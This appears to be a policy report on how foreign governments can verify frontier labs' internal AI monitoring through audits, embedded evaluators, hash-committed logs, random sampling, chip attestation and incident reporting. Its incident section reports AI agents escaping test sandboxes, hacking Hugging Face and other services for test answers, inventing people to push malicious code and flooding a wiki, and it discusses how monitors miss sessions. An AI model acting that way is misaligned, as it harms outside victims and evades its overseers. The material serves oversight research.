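The labs' security argument is reasonable, because each additional outsider who learns how a monitor works is another possible route for a thief. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole a key in March 2026 that let them use public models at METR's expense, and that others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

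Evaluators can protect confidential information without giving up access. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having AI summarise documents that the auditors aren't allowed to read. But if the evidence never leaves the building, a second auditor can't check the first one's work later, and an AI summary may be inaccurate.

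Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It said its redactions to METR's November assessment protected information that could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible for a study of how fast a lab is progressing, because the evidence that would convince readers would also be useful to competitors. If faster progress is itself dangerous, publishing details of how to achieve it could add to the danger.

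The same argument is much weaker for safeguards. Knowing what share of agent sessions reach a monitor, how many hours the monitor was down and how long staff took to respond to a warning would do little to help anyone train a better model. Publishing these figures might embarrass the lab, and very detailed ones might be useful to an attacker, but rounded ones would reveal little. Cotra goes further and wants labs to see each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. When a lab refuses to share information, a government negotiating with it should therefore ask whether that information is about how the lab trains its models or about its safeguards.

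Audits also take considerable work from the labs, which have to prepare documents, set up accounts and take senior engineers away from other work. METR thanked staff at all four labs for their substantial effort. This work is unlikely to stop a company the size of Google, but it could be a burden on a small developer. Qualified auditors are scarcer than lab staff time. Brundage and colleagues consider training many more auditors quickly, without lowering standards, one of the most urgent problems. A small country would be competing for them with the labs and larger governments. Brundage and colleagues also point out that companies already open sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

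### Evaluators who stay inside

An auditor who visits for a few weeks sees a company's models and safeguards only as they are at that time, and both keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want periodic deep assessments combined with automatic monitoring and new reviews after major changes. Evaluators who stay at the company could notice such changes as they happen.

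In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly committed to this idea and called on every frontier lab to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed putting evaluators inside labs by law, along with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. Labs that already host evaluators would certainly find such a law easier to comply with than a newcomer would.

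Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The main similarity is that both work inside the company. A bank examiner is a public official who has a legal right to see the bank's records, reports to a regulator that can penalise the bank, and keeps the job even if the bank takes offence. METR's team relies on an agreement with Anthropic, so it has much less power if the company refuses to cooperate. It is more open, however, because it publishes its findings, while bank examiners' reports usually stay confidential. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

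A law like Amodei's would fix the weakness for the government that passed it, but other governments would still depend on what that government chose to share. Banking offers a partial answer. Supervisors from the countries where a large bank operates meet in "supervisory colleges", where the home country's supervisor shares its findings in confidence. If the United States ever made embedded evaluators compulsory, its allies could ask for a similar arrangement, preferably while the law was still in draft.

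### What a foreign government needs before relying on a report

A government that had no part in commissioning a report doesn't choose what the report examines. METR asked about rogue deployments. A health ministry that buys a lab's models might care more about whether the lab's internal agents can reach hospital data, and a cyber agency about how quickly the lab would warn a victim abroad, but neither can assume METR looked into these questions.

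Accountants offer a limited check called an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which the client specifies the checks and the accountant reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. A government could ask for something similar. An evaluator already working inside the lab could count the agent sessions in the computer-use records for three dates the lab does not know in advance, compare the counts with the log and report the difference. The evaluator could publish the resulting four or five numbers without revealing trade secrets. The lab would have to agree, but refusing such a small request would also be informative.

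British members of parliament are finding it harder to obtain the full text of a report. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and technology, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted November report or a reason for each cut (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the missing material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He pointed out that a reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a committee that would read it in private.

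Byrne's argument is stronger, although a lab may fairly ask how well a parliamentary committee can keep a secret. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has no power to settle the matter by itself. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists legal powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims and controls on internal deployment among the gaps in British regulation. Nothing public shows whether the AI Security Institute has seen the redacted evidence. If Britain's parliament can't get the full text, a country with less access and a smaller market shouldn't plan on getting it either.

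There are useful options between sharing the full report and sharing only a summary. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a redacted version and give the full one to their boards, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. A foreign government could ask to be one of those regulators, or to send one cleared official to read the report in a lab's office. If it gets only the public version, it should at least insist on a list of what is missing and the evaluator's view of whether each gap matters, as METR supplied in November.

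A government also has to decide whether to trust the evaluator. No organisation accredits frontier AI auditors, so anyone can use the title. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals to inspect and discipline audit firms. They also want disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors. A government can already ask each evaluator for the names, previous employers and financial interests of the people who worked on a report.

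Most professional auditors take their fees from the companies they examine, which gives them a reason to avoid losing the client. METR relies on donations instead, which avoids this problem but creates a smaller risk that donors' opinions will influence its work. A group of middle powers could pay into a common fund for evaluations. The European AI Office already pays METR for advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. However, a company can still refuse access to a publicly funded evaluator unless the law gives the government power to appoint one itself.

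Finally, a government may have no legal claim against an evaluator whose report is wrong. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who had relied on its published accounts to buy shares. Courts in Australia and Canada have since reached similar results. A government that merely downloads an evaluator's report would probably be in an even weaker position than those investors. To have a claim, it should be named in the report as a party entitled to rely on the findings. An evaluator will accept this only with a limit on damages, and a non-profit may not accept it at all.

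Money would be poor compensation for a missed danger. More useful terms would require the evaluator to correct mistakes publicly, keep its working papers so that others can repeat the assessment, and set an expiry date for each finding. The lab should have to tell everyone relying on the report when it changes a safeguard the report describes. METR's pilot gave foreign governments none of these rights, and those governments had neither paid for the pilot nor asked for the rights.

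## Checking logs and computers from a distance by attestation

A government would depend less on an outside evaluator if the lab's computers produced evidence that officials abroad could check for themselves. Attestation is meant to provide this, through cryptographic or hardware evidence that a particular computer ran particular software or that nobody has changed a record. Phones already use such hardware to protect fingerprint checks, and cloud companies sell it to customers with sensitive data. A foreign institute could use attestation to learn a good deal about the agent sessions a lab lists, but much less about any it leaves out.

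### How a hash fixes a log

A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code, or to recover a file from its code unless the file is short enough to guess.

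A lab could use a hash to commit to its log without showing the log to anyone:

1. At the end of each day, the lab lists that day's agent sessions, one per line. Each line contains the start time, the agent's permissions, a hash of the full transcript and the monitor's verdict.
2. The lab hashes the list and sends the 64 characters to a foreign institute, which notes when they arrived.
3. The lab puts that hash at the top of the next day's list. Changing an old line would now change every later hash as well.
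4. Months later, the institute asks for the list and one of the transcripts and hashes them itself. If the results don't match the hashes it already holds, somebody has changed the record.

The lab can also prove that one line was on the list without revealing the others. It hashes the lines in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, which it sends to the institute. To prove later that a line was on a list of a million, the lab supplies only that line and about 20 intermediate hashes. It should add a random string to each line before hashing, because otherwise the institute could guess a short entry and test the guess.

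To use this method, the institute only has to trust the hash function, which cryptographers have failed to break in more than twenty years, and its own record of the date. But a hash only shows that the log hasn't changed since the lab committed to it, so it can't reveal anything false the lab wrote beforehand. Committing more often helps, since a lab that sends a hash every hour has less time to alter the log after a bad session.

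Software that works roughly like this already exists. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) presents K-Veritas, a tool that lets researchers prove which experiments they ran. It can also record the sessions of one or more AI agents as a chain of hashes, which an outside service signs without seeing the sessions' contents. A government that relied on this service would have to trust its operator. The developers acknowledge gaps and want to add evidence from hardware and several independent signing services.

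### Picking sessions at random

Suppose the lab claims that it logs every session and that an automated monitor reviews at least 99% of them. Once the lab has committed to a list of sessions, the institute can test this claim by picking sessions at random and checking whether the monitor reviewed each one.

Suppose that a share p of the listed sessions never reached the monitor. A random pick lands on a reviewed session with probability 1 − p, and n picks all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one unreviewed session is therefore:

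1 − (1 − p)^n

If a share p of sessions was never reviewed, the chance that n random picks include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For that chance to be at least 95%, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The institute therefore needs 299 picks if 1% of sessions were never reviewed, and 2,995 if 0.1% were. These numbers work about as well for ten million sessions as for a hundred thousand. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for records of data-centre traffic, where 3,200 checks would detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence.

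The lab's claim allows for up to 1% of sessions to go unreviewed, so finding one would not prove the lab wrong. If exactly 1% were unreviewed, the institute should expect to find about three in 299 picks, and would find seven or more only about 3% of the time. Finding seven or more would therefore be good evidence that the lab had overstated its coverage. If the institute found none, it could be 95% confident that the true share was below 1%.

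Random sampling is poor at finding very rare lapses. If one session in a million escaped review, the institute would need to check about three million sessions for a 95% chance of finding one that did. Software could perhaps check that many, but people could not. The institute can do better by sampling the most dangerous agents separately. For instance, if it picked 299 sessions from each of ten groups, it would have a 95% chance of detecting a lapse that affected 1% of sessions in any given group, including a small team with unusually wide permissions.

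The lab must not be able to predict which sessions will be picked, and it may worry that the institute will pick sessions for the secrets in them. A "coin-flip protocol", which Cankaya and colleagues use for another purpose, would solve both problems. The lab and the institute each choose a random number and exchange hashes of the numbers. They then reveal the numbers and combine them to pick the sessions, so neither side can steer the choice.

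The lab itself wrote "reviewed" on each line, so the institute still needs a way to check that claim. It could run the monitor again on transcripts it picks and compare the verdicts. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar check for customers who pay a company to train or run a model. The company computes its own hashes as it works, and the customer repeats parts of the work in a sealed environment, allowing for small differences in arithmetic between machines. If the repeated verdict matches one that the lab committed to on the day of the session, the monitor very probably reviewed the session by that evening, though it may not have done so in time to stop anything. To learn what ran at a given moment, the institute needs evidence from the computer itself.

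### How a chip signs a statement about its software

Remote attestation depends on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Some chips contain a secret key that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. They also have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where a program can run without interference from the rest of the machine.

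If a lab ran its monitor in such an area, attestation could work as follows:

1. As the monitor loads, the chip hashes the program and its settings. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
2. The institute sends a new random number, so that the lab can't pass off an old statement as a new one.
3. The monitor reviews a session and gives a verdict. The chip then signs a statement containing the measurement, the random number and a hash of the session and verdict.
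4. The institute checks the signature against the chip maker's published certificate. It then compares the measurement with that of the version it expects.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds a useful precaution to the last step. A public agency using AI to judge grant applications would sign a description of the approved setup and place it in a public log in advance, so that it couldn't quietly change the definition of "approved" later. A lab could do the same with each new version of its monitor.

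With attestation, the institute has to trust more parties than with a plain hash. It has to trust that the chip maker, which depending on the system may be a company such as Intel or a cloud provider such as Amazon, kept its signing keys safe and built the protected area well. Users sometimes have to trust other software too. In the prototype that *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes, users rely on the AI service's own software to check the graphics chips that run the model.

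The chip maker may not be independent of the lab. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so a signature from one of them would be Google vouching for itself. Amazon makes chips that Anthropic uses and has invested in the company. Nvidia would be a more independent signer, but the labs are among its biggest customers, and it is American, which would matter to a government worried about pressure from Washington.

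Someone also has to establish that the expected program is a real monitor. The institute can read an open-source program itself, but a lab is unlikely to publish its internal monitor. An auditor with inside access could examine the monitor and give the institute the monitor's measurement. The institute could then recognise that exact version from abroad, but the auditor would have to return whenever the lab changed it.

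*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of such a system for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. A wrapper program passed the agent's answers through a safety filter, and Amazon's hardware signed evidence that the wrapper had run. In simulated attacks, the researchers altered the filter's code, the signed statement or the agent's answer, and the check detected the change every time. The system took about a third longer on average to run its tasks. Signing took another tenth of a second, and users could check the result in about five milliseconds.

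These delays would be acceptable for many purposes, but the test was easier than the one a lab would face. The AI models behind the agent and the safety filter ran on outside services, so the signed evidence covered the program that called the models but not the models. A lab whose monitor is a large AI model would need attestation from the AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that attestation from AI chips needs more research before governments can rely on it. The paper considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant current chip because the H100's protected area is on the AI chip itself.

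### Proof that a monitor ran

Jin and colleagues also tested how well their filters worked. Llama Guard 3, a content filter made by Meta, caught 54% of the unsafe material, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. Every answer could therefore carry valid proof that the filter had run, even though the filter missed nearly half of the unsafe material. The researchers warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

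Attestation works best for checking operation claims. If the hardware is sound, attestation can show that a particular version of the monitor processed a particular session, and hashes can show that nobody has edited the result. Attestation can also support a coverage claim, but only if the list of sessions is complete. Neither method shows that the monitor detects sabotage or that anyone acts on its warnings.

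Attestation could still make a test of effectiveness more useful. Suppose an evaluator gives a monitor 200 staged transcripts of harmful behaviour and the monitor flags 150 of them. By itself, this result applies only to the copy the evaluator tested. With attestation, the institute could confirm that the same version reviewed the lab's real sessions for the next three months. Real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the staged kind, but the lab couldn't show evaluators a better monitor than the one it uses.

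### Sessions missing from the list

Suppose a lab runs a million sessions in a month and lists 900,000 of them, all properly reviewed. The institute would find nothing wrong however many sessions it picked from the list, although the true coverage is 90%. The hashes would match and the chips' signatures would be valid, so the institute could discover the missing sessions only with an independent count.

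One approach is to measure the computers. Agents run on expensive AI chips that people can count and whose electricity use they can meter. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examine three ways to compare total computing with declared work:

- The verifier counts the hours that chips were active and estimates how many hours the declared work should have taken if the lab ran it efficiently.
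- The verifier uses the chips' power consumption to estimate how many calculations they performed, and compares this with the calculations in the declared work.
- The verifier checks whether the pattern of power use or data traffic over time fits the declared work.

All three are imprecise. A chip may do anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of the calculations it is theoretically capable of, depending on the task and how well engineers have set it up. Two data centres with the same number of active chips can therefore do very different amounts of work.

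If meters showed ten million chip-hours in a month and the lab's records accounted for 9.2 million, the missing 800,000 would be enough to keep about 1,100 chips busy all month, which could run a great many agents. But if the estimate could be wrong by 10% either way, the gap might be only measurement error. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, and warn that smaller ones could fall within the margin of error. Such methods might reveal a large undeclared fleet of agents, but probably not one team that had exempted itself from monitoring.

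This kind of accounting also requires far more disclosure than the original question does. The same chips train models, run experiments and serve customers, so to work out internal agents' share of the computing, the institute would need a declaration of everything else the chips did.

Starting from the work agents leave behind may be more practical. Financial auditors look for missing entries by picking delivery notes from the warehouse and checking that each appears in the accounts. An institute could likewise pick agent-written changes from the lab's code and ask for the matching session in the committed list. If 1% of the changes came from unlisted sessions, 299 picks would again give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This check misses sessions that changed no code, and the code records also belong to the lab. But engineers need those records for their daily work, so falsifying them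 would be awkward and many people might notice.

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the data centre's connections to the outside world. Devices on every cable would hash the data going in and out, and an auditor could later ask for the data behind any hash. Optical splitters would let the lab and the auditor each watch the other's equipment, so they wouldn't need a processor that both trusted. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts.

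Nobody has yet tested the full design. It depends on physical checks that the data centre has no other connections, and the researchers acknowledge that some hidden communication would remain possible even then. They designed it mainly for traffic with outside customers, so work that an internal agent does entirely within the data centre, such as altering the training of the next model, would not pass through the devices. They are working on extra devices for the internal network.

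### What RAND found feasible

Baker and colleagues wrote for states that want to check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They reviewed research, interviewed 18 experts and described six verification approaches that could back each other up.

| Approach | How it would work | State in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Some features exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
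| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips, and the verifier compares them with declared work | The analysis is unsolved, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use and other signals from the chips | Estimating the work done is unsolved, and the verifier needs secure computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to the verifier in confidence | Ready to use, but results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
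| Staff interviews | The verifier questions employees and looks for inconsistencies | Simple and well established, but skilled liars may get through |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Well established, but hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expected that a determined state could get round the three technical approaches until research had made substantial progress. One reason is the security record of existing chips. A graduate student with a laptop defeated one of Intel's security chips in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory.

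The paper gives some partial figures but no overall timetable or budget. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Putting a sensor on every chip would take millions of sensors, although one per rack would be enough if the verifier accepted larger errors. Storing records of how people use a model would add about 0.01% to the cost of running it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives feasibility ratings and development times, such as "1–2 years", for its mechanisms. But it warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification much harder.

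Some of this pessimism doesn't apply to a middle power checking an American lab. Baker and colleagues had to assume that a hostile state might enlist its chip designers, factories and cloud companies in a deception. Australia, for example, might reasonably assume that Nvidia would not sabotage its own chips to help a lab exaggerate its monitoring, so existing hardware might be good enough for that purpose. But the middle power is worse off in that a lab has no obligation to a foreign institute unless it has signed an agreement or a law applies to it, whereas the states in the paper have agreed to let each other check.

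Approaches that rely on people could also help find missing sessions. Baker and colleagues suggest asking employees, in confidence, whether a company's declarations match what they know. An engineer whose team's agents were absent from the list could quickly point out the omission, which power meters might never detect. Still, a foreign institute would need the lab's permission to interview staff, and employees would need protection under the law of the country where they work.

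### Prototypes and pilots

A pilot involving Google and Singapore is the closest a frontier lab is publicly known to have come to letting a foreign state use this technology. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes the pilot in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The test was meant to keep both Google's model and the evaluators' questions secret. Singapore's AI safety institute lent some of its non-public test questions. It also helped to scrutinise the system, as did AVERI, the non-profit that promotes frontier AI audits.

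The Google pilot went further than an earlier one by staff from Anthropic and Britain's institute, because it used a real proprietary model and questions that Singapore wanted to keep secret. The earlier pilot used a protected area on Nvidia's H100 chips and, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own. Both pilots tested models, and neither examined a lab's internal logs or monitors. No frontier lab has publicly given a foreign state attested evidence about its internal agents.

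Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes two projects to build equipment that checks what a data centre is doing. Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, is combining network taps with a method for repeating a model's calculations, on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to servers in a research cluster for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, which should make the results more credible than those from a company's own tests. One of Amodo's examples of a claim worth proving bears directly on internal deployment: that the model a lab uses for its own AI research is a specific one that has passed certain tests.

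The field is tiny. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, posted in August 2026 by Amodo's head under the name tomsmilton, estimated that about 15 full-time engineers worldwide were working on it and that total spending to date was under £15 million. He wants Britain's institute to start a team and run joint experiments with labs and other governments, and he admits that this would be good for his company. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also described a small group of engineers. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, posted by David (in Somerville) on December 1, 2026, concluded that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. David is not an expert, but nothing in the published pilots contradicts his conclusion.

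The field's small size is also an opportunity for a middle power. A grant of a few million pounds would be a large share of all the money spent on the field so far, and a country that hosts data centres could offer one for experiments without needing a frontier lab's help.

### Secrecy and security

The labs' worries about trade secrets also apply to agent transcripts, which contain code, research plans and sometimes the design of the next model. But a hash reveals none of this, and the lab has to open only the sessions the institute picks. It could open them in its own office, or in a sealed computer that releases only a yes or a no. At least one government body takes this solution seriously. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of both AI developers and data owners.

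The more a lab restricts access to the evidence, the less an inspector can learn from it. A yes-or-no answer is enough to show that a session has a review record, but judging whether the monitor should have objected to what the agent did takes more than that, possibly several rounds of questions. Baker and colleagues note that showing human inspectors intermediate results weakens confidentiality, and they suggest AI inspectors whose memory the lab could wipe afterwards. AI agents have become much more capable since they wrote, but the institute would have to trust whoever made the inspecting agent, which could easily be one of the labs it wants to check.

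The checking equipment can also create risks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a network tap could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They recommend simple, open designs, and want the lab to be able to take apart a random sample of the devices and limit what the devices can transmit. Taps also need to read the traffic, so the lab would have to leave it unencrypted or share the keys under controls. These risks are a strong objection to taps inside a data centre, and a lab could reasonably refuse them until specialists had spent a long time attacking the design. The objection barely applies to sending hashes, which needs no foreign equipment in the building.

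Keeping transcripts for later checks gives thieves another target. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting them, keeping them only briefly, or storing only a sample that the verifier picks from the hashes. But Anthropic discovered its July incidents by going back through old test runs, which it could not have done if it had deleted them after a few days. A reasonable compromise would be to keep all transcripts from the agents with the widest permissions and a random sample of the rest.

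A government could start by asking a lab for a daily hash of its agent log, even before they agree on who may open the log or when. The lab would give away no secrets, and the government would need little more than an email account and a safe place to keep the messages. After a serious incident, investigators with access to the log could check whether anyone had rewritten it after the lab sent the hashes. The hashes would not show whether the log was complete or whether the monitor worked well.

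## The Hugging Face intrusion and the rules for reporting incidents

Until labs send logs abroad, foreign governments mostly rely on incident reports to learn that an internal safeguard has failed. An incident report is an account of a harmful or unexpected event that someone publishes or gives to an authority. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Both companies involved published dated accounts of it, so outsiders can reconstruct fairly precisely who knew what and when.

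### How the intrusion came to light

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents running on several of its models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents gained administrator-level control of some Hugging Face machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

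Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in first and made it public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had worked out that an autonomous AI agent was responsible and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model it was.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that the attacker was its own software. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents misbehaving on the company's network, but they still did not connect the agents to the Hugging Face break-in. They made the connection on July 20, after finding Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved. By the time they warned Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those logins while dealing with the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI computer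 in its records. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true but incomplete. The alert came six days after the last break-in at Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and confirming what had happened required Hugging Face's records. An official who read only the July statement would have thought better of OpenAI's monitoring than the August timeline justifies.

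OpenAI's staff had also missed earlier chances to respond. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 a second investigation found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the takeover did not know about the agents' message exchange or grasp its significance. The company accepts that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

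This is unusually good evidence for assessing effectiveness claims. The monitoring tools raised two alarms before the break-in. The failure was in how people interpreted the alarms and decided whom to tell, so a test of the monitor alone would not have revealed it.

### What other governments heard

OpenAI released the details in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on July 23. On July 28, OpenAI added that its models had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. The full technical report appeared on August 26, just over five weeks after the first statement.

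OpenAI refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1", perhaps at the service's request, so a foreign official can't tell which country it is in. OpenAI's description of its response mentions lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and a software supplier, but no government. OpenAI may have briefed some governments privately. According to Gizmodo, the company wrote in September that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide" on such issues, but an official in Nairobi can't tell from that statement whether Kenya is included.

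At least one foreign agency, Thailand's computer emergency team, published a notice based on what OpenAI had already posted. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), published on July 31, reported that the incident had affected more organisations than OpenAI first reported. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Anthropic's July cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-written summary and a warning that it does not represent the organisation's official views. Such services save officials time, but they depend on someone first making the incident public.

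### The disclosures that followed

Anthropic began searching its old tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found its three break-ins by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April, so Anthropic had overlooked it for about three months. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and opened a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic contacted the victims on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published on July 30. Anthropic's victims might never have learned of the break-ins on their own, whereas Hugging Face would have exposed the one it suffered whatever OpenAI did.

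A government tester then had its own incident. On July 28 the security team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. Agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented people to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. It found no resulting real-world harm.

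Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was briefed the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute told OpenAI on August 3, according to a statement the company published the next day (OpenAI, 2026), when the institute also told the public. So for six days the British government knew something about OpenAI's model that OpenAI did not. The same statement says that, in a separate case, the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that a model had broken into a real website.

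Some writers cite the British case by a reference number, INC-2026-07-28-01. The number appears in an article by the software company SoftwareSeni, whose figures match the institute's, and it fits the date the institute detected the problem. The incident is therefore genuine, but the institute's web account doesn't use the number, so officials would do better to cite the report by its title and date. The longer technical report is also public. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes a passage in which the institute says it can't be sure how far the model understood that its targets were real.

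In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. The day after the researchers revealed the episode, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had stayed quiet for weeks.

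Eleven days later, OpenAI published the six further cases mentioned earlier, together with a new procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case for review (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties and are the most likely to have a victim abroad, take longer and have no fixed deadline.

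The procedure covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. It applies even when nobody has been hurt, which makes it broader than any of the legal duties described below, but it is voluntary. Employees who think managers were wrong to withhold a case can appeal only to more senior managers.

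| Event | Earliest known activity | Who found it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified its own models on July 20 | July 16 from the victim, July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | April | Anthropic, in a review that OpenAI's news prompted | July 30 |
| AISI's hacking test | July 25 | AISI's security team, on July 28 | August 4 |
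| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | Weeks before September | OpenAI knew but did not disclose it; outside researchers found it | September 4 |
| OpenAI's six cases | October 2025 | OpenAI | September 16 |

### Who has to report, and to whom

OpenAI described its September disclosures as voluntary, because the industry has no shared standard. Some legal duties exist, but most apply only at a much higher level of harm.

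California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

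- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, for example through an AI-run cyberattack.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

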